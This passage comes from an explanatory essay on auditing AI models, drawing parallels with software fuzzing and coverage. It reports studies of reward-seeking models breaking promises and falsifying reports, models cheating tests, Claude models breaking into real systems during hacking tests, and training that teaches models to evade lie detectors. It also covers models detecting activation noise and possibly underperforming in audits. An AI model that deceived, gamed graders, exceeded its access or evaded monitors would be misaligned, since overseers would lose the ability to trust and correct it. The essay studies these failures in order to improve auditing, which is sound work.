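| 0.75 | 37.1% | 83.0% | 70.1% |

For Llama-2, the same test set can count as nearly complete or barely a third complete, depending on the threshold the tester chooses. Neither figure measures how much of the model's behaviour the test set explored.

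#### Errors and harmless changes

The main experiment separated the effect of errors from the effect of adding more texts. Ren and colleagues made small changes to the wording or spelling of each text to build two extra sets, one where the changes made the model give a wrong answer and one where similar changes did not change its answer. For example, changing "How" to "Htow" in one question had no effect, but changing "medicine" to "medicwne" made the model misjudge whether two questions were equivalent.

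Adding the errors raised coverage on most measures, sometimes a lot, but adding the harmless changes raised it by almost as much. One measure counts neurons that go above or below the range seen in training. For models like Llama-2, which write text one token at a time, this measure rose by 22.1 percentage points with the errors and 21.6 with the harmless changes. Across all the measures and types of model, Ren and colleagues found that the errors raised coverage by an average of about 0.3 points more than the harmless changes did. Many of the differences were statistically significant, so coverage does seem to respond to errors, but very weakly. The clearest exception was plain neuron coverage at the highest threshold on models like Llama-2, where the errors added 4.1 points and the harmless changes 1.9.

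Coverage worked better as a measure of variety. Ren and colleagues compared the original 5,000 texts with sets made by repeatedly making slight changes to a small number of texts. On the classification tasks, coverage ranked the sets correctly in 26 of 33 cases. It also gave the expected ranking in 30 of 33 cases when all the texts in a set came from a single category. An auditor could therefore use coverage to check that a large collection of prompts isn't mostly the same prompt reworded.

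#### Coverage as a guide

Ren and colleagues also built a coverage-guided fuzzer for text. It changed 1,000 starting texts by replacing words with synonyms, altering tenses and repeating words, and kept the changed texts that increased coverage. Each strategy generated 10,000 new texts for the classification tasks.

| Strategy | Texts that caused an error |
|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 |
| Guided by neuron coverage | 1,604 |
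| Guided by values above or below the training range | 1,815 |
| Guided by values above the training range | 1,801 |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 |

Plain neuron coverage found 15 more errors than random changes, which could easily be chance. All three measures together found 456 more, an increase of 29%. The same combination also damaged translations and summaries more, lowering a standard quality score by 10.65%, compared with 7.11% for random changes.

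Ren and colleagues describe the improvement as slight and warn about how much computation coverage requires on large models. A 29% gain would still be worthwhile if it took little extra computation, but it is small compared with the gain coverage gives ordinary fuzzers. On GNU patch, AFL's full feedback added more than 20 times as many transitions as blind changes did. The two results measure different things, so this comparison is rough.

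These experiments also differ considerably from a search for dangerous cognition. The errors were wrong answers after small changes of wording, which a computer can detect by comparing two answers. Averaging activations over tokens could hide what an auditor is looking for. If a neuron has an activation of 10 at one token and 0 at the other 49, its average is 0.2, below even the lowest threshold in the table.

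### Counting sparse autoencoder features

Features from a sparse autoencoder look like better units of coverage than neurons. Only a few are active at once, so a couple of dozen prompts will leave many of them unactivated. An auditor could keep a list of features, note which ones the prompts have activated, and write new prompts to activate the rest.

However, the list of features depends on the autoencoder as well as the model. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations from different random starting points learn partly different features. A larger dictionary also often splits a feature into several narrower ones. A small dictionary might have one feature for legal writing, while a larger one has separate features for contracts, court judgments, patents and statutes. A prompt containing a contract would activate the only legal feature in the first dictionary but just one of four in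 the second.

In this hypothetical example, an auditor runs the same 100,000 prompts through one model and measures coverage with three dictionaries. All the figures are invented.

| Dictionary | Features | Active on at least one prompt | Coverage | Active on exactly one prompt | New features expected in the next 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 16,000 | 14,400 | 90% | 200 | 2 |
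| Small, different random start | 16,000 | 13,600 | 85% | 300 | 3 |
| Large | 128,000 | 76,800 | 60% | 6,000 | 60 |

The last column is the Good–Turing estimate multiplied by 1,000. An auditor who stops at 90% coverage would be finished with the first dictionary but far from finished with the third, even though the prompts and the model are the same. The Good–Turing estimate doesn't give a consistent stopping point either, since it also changes by a factor of 30.

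Choosing the largest dictionary available would not help much. Some of its features may never activate on any text, like code that no input can reach, so even an exhaustive search might not get close to 100% coverage. A dictionary can also lack the one feature that matters, as it did in the test with the model that exploited reward-model biases. An auditor could have activated every feature in that dictionary without finding one for the model's motive.

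Dangerous cognition may also consist of a combination of harmless features. When a model plans to deceive a user about a failed test, the active features might include ones for software tests, the user's expectations and leaving things out, all of which are also active in innocent conversations. With 16,000 features there are about 128 million pairs, and far more combinations of three.

Searching a feature requires examining it as well as activating it. A fuzzer's oracle checks every run automatically, so any code the fuzzer reaches gets at least a basic test. An auditor's prompts, however, might activate 14,400 features, of which somebody examines 500. Reporting both numbers would be more honest.

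Feature coverage could still be useful for comparing sets of prompts. An auditor can fix one dictionary in advance, count how many of its features each set activates, and repeat the count with a second dictionary to see whether the ranking holds. Researchers could also test whether coverage is a useful guide for searching. Using models with planted flaws, they could check whether prompts chosen to activate new features reveal more flaws than an equal number of random prompts.

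### Bugs in code that tests have already run

Coverage is an imperfect measure for software too. Running a line of code shows only that the line worked with the values it had at the time. The fuzzer in the invented example had exercised all five transitions before it found the crash, so a tester who stopped at 100% coverage would have missed the bug.

In 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a library that many services use to process video. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem.

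Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. In the H.264 video format, each frame consists of one or more slices. FFmpeg numbers the slices and keeps a table showing which slice owns each block of the picture, with 65,535 marking unowned positions. Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame, so no slice gets that number. But in a frame built with 65,536 slices, the last one is number 65,535. FFmpeg then treats a position that doesn't exist as part of that slice and writes outside its memory.

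A frame with 100 slices runs much the same code as one with 60,000, so coverage gives a fuzzer almost no sign that it is getting closer to the flaw. Every fuzzer and human reviewer had missed the flaw since 2010. It was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues think an attacker would struggle to exploit it.

So high coverage is weak evidence of safety in software too, and it would be unfair to expect more of it in models. Low coverage, however, is more informative in software. If no test has run a piece of code, the tests can't have revealed a bug that occurs only there, and the tester knows where to look next. In most neural networks, nearly every weight takes part in every calculation, and a neuron below the threshold still passes its number on to later layers. Neuron coverage of 37% for Llama-2 therefore doesn't show that the tests left the other 63% of its neurons unexamined.

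Some large models send each token through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so a set of tests can miss some experts entirely. But ordinary text would probably use nearly all the experts quite soon, and the auditor would still need a way to measure how much of each one had been searched.

Misleading coverage is also less of a problem for software testers than for people searching a model's internals, because testers can find the bug by another method and confirm it with a crash. Claude Mythos Preview found the FFmpeg flaw by reading the code and running experiments. Carlini and colleagues used AddressSanitizer to check the model's reports of memory errors in FFmpeg and had not yet found a false one.

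### Stopping when new findings become rare

An auditor who has no good way to count internal states can count findings instead. Suppose the auditor reads 2,000 natural language autoencoder explanations from randomly chosen prompts and sorts anything odd into themes, such as references to Russian or suspicion of being tested. If 40 themes have each appeared in exactly one explanation, the auditor should expect about one new theme in the next 50 explanations. If only two themes have, the auditor should expect to read about 1,000 more explanations to find a new one.

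This gives a usable stopping rule, provided the reader sorts the explanations consistently. It indicates when one tool, applied to one source of prompts, has stopped producing new leads. It can't account for anything that never appears in the tool's explanations. An auditor who switches tools or prompt sources has to restart the count.

### When a search finds nothing

Suppose an auditor tests *n* prompts chosen at random from some source and finds no problem. If a share *p* of such prompts trigger the problem, and the auditor recognises it in a share *d* of those cases, the chance of finding nothing is

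*(1 − pd)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ⁿᵖᵈ*.

Suppose an auditor tests *n* randomly sampled prompts, a fraction *p* of such prompts trigger a problem, and the auditor recognises each case with probability *d*. The chance of finding no cases is (1 − *pd*)^*n*, which falls below 5% when *p* is greater than about 3/(*nd*). If the auditor finds none in 100,000 prompts, with a 50% chance of recognising each case, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 6 in 100,000 such prompts trigger the problem. At ten million conversations a day, that would still allow up to 600 cases a day.

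The calculation can therefore put an upper limit on how often a problem occurs, but it can't show that the problem never occurs. The limit applies only to prompts from the same source. It also requires a value for *d*, which auditors don't know for natural flaws. If the search method can't detect this kind of problem at all, *d* is zero and no number of prompts will reveal it.

A search can also fail by leaving out relevant material. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access,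 which contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. This is some evidence that the method works, but four incidents are a small test, because a method that caught only 48% of incidents would still find all four about one time in 20.

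This was easier than searching a model's internals. The transcripts form a definite list, so Anthropic could say how many it had scanned, and it knew what kind of event to look for. The result also concerns what the models had already done, not what they might do on a new prompt.

Claims about a model's future behaviour need more than this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the models it covers are very unlikely to have unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. It gives four kinds of support: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, how Anthropic trained these models, and an assessment of the models themselves. Only the last is a search of these models. The report treats misalignment that appears only in certain contexts separately, and lists among its limitations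 that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects. This fits the calculation above, since a random sample of prompts will soon reveal a problem that appears nearly everywhere but can easily miss one with a rare trigger.

In October, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). As their best guess, they agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions.

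Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. If those methods would probably find nothing in a dangerous model, finding nothing is weak evidence of safety. The reviewers' main reason for thinking the risk was low doesn't depend on how well anyone searched, but it will become less convincing as models become more capable.

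## Searching a model that training can change in response

A program's code stays the same during a fuzzing campaign, and a model's weights stay the same during an audit unless the auditor deliberately changes them. The difference comes after the audit, in how developers respond to what it found. When a fuzzer finds a crash, a programmer can usually trace the mistake and correct it. A developer who finds signs of deception in a model rarely has a faulty line to correct, and will probably train the model further or release a different one. Either response can leave the developer with a model whose internals are harder to read using the same search.

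This can happen in several ways:

- **Discarding flagged models.** A developer trains many candidates and rejects the ones that a detector flags.
- **Training on a detector's score.** A model gets a lower reward when the detector flags its answers, so training changes whatever set the detector off.
- **Pressure from other rewards.** The detector plays no part in training, but rewards for other things change the model's behaviour or the meaning of its activations.

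During an audit, a model with fixed weights can respond to the search only if it notices that something unusual is going on.

### Discarding flagged models

Suppose a developer has 1,000 candidate models, of which 100 are deceptive. A detector catches 90% of the deceptive models and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. The developer discards every model it flags.

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
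|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Flagged and discarded | 90 | 18 | 108 |
| Remaining | 10 | 882 | 892 |

The developer is much better off, since a model picked at random from those remaining has a 1.1% chance of being deceptive, down from 10%. But the detector has missed all ten of the deceptive models that are left, so it will raise no alarms if the developer runs it on them again. It would be a mistake to treat this as new evidence from a tool that catches 90% of deceptive models, because that rate applies to the original hundred and not to the ten it missed.

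This assumes that the detector makes the same mistakes every time, as a fixed probe does on a fixed set of prompts. If it missed the ten by chance, perhaps because it used only a small sample of each model's answers, a second run on new prompts would catch about nine of them and wrongly flag about 18 more honest models. A different detector could also help if it doesn't miss the same models.

Software testing has the same problem. If a program has 100 bugs and programmers fix the 90 that a fuzzer finds, the remaining ten are all bugs that this fuzzer missed. Testers sometimes call this the pesticide paradox, because the insects that survive a pesticide tend to be the resistant ones. Testers deal with it by changing the starting files, adding sanitizers or switching to another fuzzer.

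Discarding models doesn't make the remaining ten more deceptive, since they were already deceptive before the test. But further training can produce deceptive models that weren't among the candidates.

### How rewards change traits that nobody targeted

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Anything else that high-scoring answers have in common becomes more likely too. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how natural selection changes a trait's average value.

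Let *s* measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, such as flattery, and let *T* be the average of *s* over all the model's answers. After a training step, each answer's probability is *ω* times what it was before, and its trait score may have changed by *Δs*. The new average is therefore *E[ω(s + Δs)]*, where *E* is an average over the old probabilities. Subtracting the old average, *E[s]*, and using the fact that *ω* averages 1, we get

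*ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ωΔs]*.

The covariance is positive when training favours answers that show the trait. Suppose 10% of a model's answers contain flattery and a training step makes each of these 1.5 times as likely. The share of answers containing flattery rises to 15%, whether the grader rewards flattery itself or flattering answers merely tend to be correct.

Soubki and colleagues first tested this on an artificial model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's quality. Traits that tended to go with good answers became more common, and traits that tended to go with poor answers became rarer. A trait that no answer showed couldn't change. This last result is less reassuring for language models, because they give every possible answer at least a tiny probability.

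They then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In different runs, the suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time. They measured how much a wrong suggestion shifted the model towards the wrong answer, and the equation closely matched how this effect changed during training.

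#### When a probe goes out of date

The second term in the equation, *E[ωΔs]*, matters for probes. A flattering answer is still flattering after a training step, so *Δs* is zero for a trait measured from the text alone. But a probe measures activations along a fixed direction, and training can change which direction the model uses for a concept. If the direction for deception rotates by 60 degrees, the signal along the probe's old direction shrinks to half (the cosine of 60 degrees), even if the model deceives people as often as before.

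Soubki and colleagues note that tracking the same internal trait may require refitting the measurement at each stage of training. They avoided the problem in their experiment by training only layers after the one they measured, so their results don't show how quickly probes go out of date in ordinary training.

A saved crash file can go out of date too. If programmers add a field to a file format, the new version of the program may reject the old file before running the faulty code, so the bug seems fixed. Checking where the program stopped will usually reveal this. But a low probe score could mean either that the deception has gone or that the probe no longer detects it, and finding out which requires new labelled examples.

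### Models that learn to please the grader

Some kinds of training may favour models that are harder to audit. The clearest evidence concerns reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and does that, even when its users or developers want something else.

Ordinary tests can't easily reveal reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed about the grader:

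1. They made two copies of a model and trained each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. For the other, they said the reverse.
2. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool. Breaking the promise made the task possible to complete.
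3. They compared how often the two copies broke the promise. A model that cared only about its developer's wishes should break it less often when it believes the leadership wants honesty. A reward-seeking model should do the opposite.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training.

| Stage of training | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
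|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The percentages show the share of runs in which the model broke its promise. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern. In one run, the late version recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but reasoned that the grader would run only the unit tests and broke its promise.

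Højmark and colleagues also gave the models beliefs about harmless matters of coding style, such as whether the grader preferred single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the later versions sided with the grader more strongly, though the increase was clear on two of the four main sets and mixed on the other two. The models' preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law changed comparatively little, so they weren't simply becoming more responsive to any authority in the documents.

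Training models to cheat on tests seems to strengthen their tendency to shift towards the grader's preference. For the choice between two ways of writing a list in Python, the average shift was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 points in a version trained to cheat. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose from 2 points to 15.

Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, whose developers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The training runs for o3 and Olmo 3 differ in many ways, and nobody has shown which difference matters.

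The variety of training tasks is one candidate. A habit of working out what the grader rewards could help in nearly every task, while a trick that works in only one kind of task is rewarded only there. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough.

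#### What this means for a search

Højmark and colleagues argue that reward-seeking may be hard to remove once it appears. If a reward-seeking model correctly predicts what the grader wants, it gets the same reward as a well-intentioned model, so training doesn't correct it. When the model does misbehave and the developer trains against that behaviour, the model may learn only that the grader penalizes it in this kind of situation. A programmer's fix can also be too narrow, like the one that rejected a length of −1 but not −2, though the programmer can read the fix and see what it leaves out.

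Behavioural tests are least informative about a model like this, so looking inside it is more attractive. Højmark and colleagues cite several Anthropic findings that suggest there is something to find there. A monitor that reads activations found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was thinking about a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including ones where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, probes could distinguish tasks that were easier to cheat on from harder ones, and this distinction grew during training. When researchers steered the model away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell.

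That drop in reward is good evidence that the representation affects what the model does. It also means that penalising the representation would conflict with the ordinary reward, which the model earns partly by using that representation.

### Training on a detector's score

Models trained against a detector have sometimes learned to evade it. In other experiments, training with a lie detector made models more honest. This was more likely when the detector caught most lies and when training kept the model close to its original behaviour.

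An invented example shows why these conditions matter. Suppose a model faces questions where a successful lie earns a higher score than an honest answer. At the start, 20% of its answers are honest, 79% are lies that the detector catches, and 1% are lies that it misses. Each training step halves the share of caught lies, multiplies the share of missed lies by 1.5, leaves the share of honest answers alone, and then rescales all three to add up to 100%.

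| Training steps | Honest | Lies the detector catches | Lies it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 79.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 66.5% | 8.2% | 25.3% |
| 10 | 25.7% | 0.1% | 74.2% |

The number of alarms falls throughout, but honesty rises and then falls. A developer who stopped after five steps would have a much more honest model than before. One who continued until the alarms had almost disappeared would have a model that lies about three quarters of the time.

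With a better detector that missed lies in only 0.01% of answers at the start, 97% of answers would be honest after ten steps, but undetected lies would make up 62% of answers after 20. If undetected lies earned no more reward than honest answers, they would never become more common relative to honest answers, and about 95% of answers would end up honest even with the weaker detector. So it helps to remove the extra reward for undetected lies as well as to improve the detector.

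Real training doesn't keep these three groups separate or change them at constant rates. Learning to tell the truth on one question may also make the model more honest on others. If so, brief training with an imperfect detector could do more good than the example suggests.

Developers can also use a model's internals in training without scoring them, as in latent adversarial training. This method made one Llama model resist the "Here" attack, though the gain was in refusing harmful requests, not in honesty.

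Software has a rough equivalent of training on a detector's score. If a manager paid programmers to reduce crashes, some might make the program ignore errors and keep running with corrupted data. The fuzzer would then report fewer crashes, though the program would be no safer. But another programmer could see this change in the code, whereas a model's developers would have to find the equivalent change among billions of weights.

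### Noticing the search

A model can behave differently in an audit without new training if it can tell it is being audited. Højmark and colleagues saw this when they put the grader's preferences in the prompt. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. This is partly why the researchers chose to change models' beliefs through training documents instead.

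Those models detected something in the text. Noise injection leaves the text unchanged, so it might be harder to detect. In spring 2026, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues at LawZero, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models could detect when someone had disturbed their activations. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* covers four open models: Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

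They disturbed the activations for one sentence of the prompt, at every layer, with either Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of size *σ* or dropout, which sets each number to zero with probability *p* and scales up the rest. Some developers use dropout during training to stop a model from relying too heavily on any one number.

#### Finding the disturbed sentence

In the first experiment, the prompt contained two sentences, and the model had to identify which one the researchers had disturbed. Without a disturbance, most models were right about half the time, as expected from guessing. Once the disturbance was strong enough, all four were right about 80% of the time or more for both dropout and noise, and the two Qwen models reached 100%.

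Fornasiere and colleagues tested whether the disturbance just made the models more likely to name the disturbed sentence, whatever the question. They disturbed one of two sentences and asked an easy question about their content, such as which was about animals. A model that always named the disturbed sentence would get half of these right. The models got more than 95% right over a range of disturbances strong enough to affect their answers to the first question.

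| Model | Dropout rate *p* | Noise size *σ* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 to 0.46 | 0.01 to 0.011 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.10 to 0.84 | 0.01 to 0.66 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.04 to 0.46 | 0.05 to 0.105 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.14 to 0.58 | 0.09 to 0.24 |

Each range starts at the lowest strength that affected the model's ability to find the disturbed sentence and ends where the model began to fail the easy questions. Llama's range for noise is so narrow that this check supports its result only weakly. The evidence from the Qwen models is much stronger.

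#### Naming the disturbance

Identifying which disturbance the researchers had used was much harder for the models. When asked to choose between "dropout" and "noise" for a single disturbed sentence, only Qwen3-32B showed any sign of distinguishing them, and it mostly answered "dropout" for both. At the weakest settings, it was right on 96.2% of dropout sentences and 4.3% of noise sentences. At the strongest, these figures rose to 99.2% and 15.5%. With equal numbers of each kind of sentence, its overall accuracy would rise only from about 50% to 57%.

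The words "masking" and "jitter" gave a clearer result because the model had no strong preference between them. With strong noise, it correctly chose "jitter" 89.6% of the time. Fornasiere and colleagues also tried 50 pairs of control labels on Qwen3-32B. Unrelated labels such as "rotation" and "permutation" didn't produce the same pattern, so the model seems to connect the disturbances with the meanings of the words.

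With nine labelled examples of each disturbance in the prompt, Qwen3-32B averaged over 70% accuracy and Qwen3-14B did about as well. Llama and Olmo improved only modestly. Olmo's accuracy ranged from 25% to 75% because it tended to call whichever disturbance was stronger "dropout".

Finally, they swapped the labels in the examples. If the words meant nothing to Qwen3-32B in this context, it should have learned the swapped labels just as easily. With one example of each disturbance, it did better with the correct labels at almost every combination of strengths, by up to about 21 percentage points. Swapping the meaningless labels X and Y made little consistent difference.

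#### What follows for noise-based audits

An auditor can't assume that a model has no information about the noise. The noise has to be strong enough to disrupt concealment, and a model may well be able to detect noise that strong.

However, the experiments made detection easy. Fornasiere and colleagues told the models in the prompt that there would be a disturbance, and in the first test also gave them an undisturbed sentence for comparison. The models only had to choose between two answers, and couldn't reason first. An auditor who adds noise to every token gives the model no clean text to compare, and the weight noise that Tice and colleagues used is a different kind of disturbance. Fornasiere and colleagues didn't test whether a model would notice noise without a hint, conclude that someone was auditing it, or change its behaviour in response.

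If a model did all this, it might underperform more carefully, so that the auditor finds nothing. Or it might start doing its best, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the noise had broken a fragile mechanism. One control would be to tell the undisturbed model that someone has disturbed its activations. If its answers change as much as they do under real noise, the auditor can't attribute the effect of the noise to damage.

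Fornasiere and colleagues are more concerned about a model that can tell training from use. If developers used dropout only in training, a model that recognised it could behave well there and differently afterwards. This risk remains hypothetical, because none of the four models was trained with dropout or noise, according to the models' technical manuals, and only one showed signs of naming them without examples. Fornasiere and colleagues also consider the dropout signal relatively easy to remove. Clues in the text of a test are probably harder to remove, and models can pick up on them without mentioning them.

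Some software also resists testing. Developers worried about attackers can release a version of a program that is deliberately hard to fuzz, for instance one that runs slowly in code that ordinary users rarely reach, and keep a normal version for their own testers. Some malware stays inactive when it detects that it is running in an analyst's test environment. In software, though, someone designed the resistance, and an analyst who finds the relevant code can often remove it.

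### Keeping a detector useful

The simplest precaution is to keep at least one detector out of training and reserve it for the final check. Ideally, a separate team would build that detector from different examples. This costs money, and the developer gives up whatever the reserved detector could have contributed to training. The protection is also incomplete, because two probes that rely on the same pattern in the activations will both fail if training removes that pattern.

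Engineers can train a model against a reserved detector even if they keep its score out of the reward. They do this by hand if they keep adjusting the training data until the detector stops raising alarms, and to a lesser degree if they delete the conversations it flags before training the next model. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, so developers may soon have to decide whether to use such alarms to change their training data.

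A record of every use of a detector helps others judge how much to trust a clean result. Suppose a developer produces ten versions of a model, all of them deceptive, and the detector has an independent 10% chance of missing each one. The chance that at least one version passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Someone who sees only the version that passed would think the detector had a 90% chance of catching it. The record should therefore include the failed versions, the prompts and what the developer changed after each test. Keeping this record takes staff time, and companies may not want outsiders to read about their failures.

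Auditors could also tell the developer only whether a model passed, not which answers triggered a detector. This gives engineers much less to tune against but makes a real fault harder to fix. A reasonable compromise might be to share full details from the detectors used during development and only a verdict from the reserved detector.

After any substantial retraining, someone has to test the detector again on new labelled examples and refit it if necessary. This is hard because reliable examples of deception are scarce. Models with planted flaws can help, but tools that examine a model's internals have done worse on models that researchers trained more strongly not to confess, so success on an easier set wouldn't show that the detector still works.

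When a search finds a problem, the safest response is to look for its cause. For Claude's Russian replies, a developer could remove the half-translated training data without penalising the model for what the autoencoder's explanations contained, so the autoencoder would still be useful for checking the result. Removing the cause takes longer than adding a penalty, and sometimes there may be no faulty data to remove. If a model has become reward-seeking because that earned high scores on thousands of varied tasks, removing the cause could mean changing or giving up some of the training that made the model capable.
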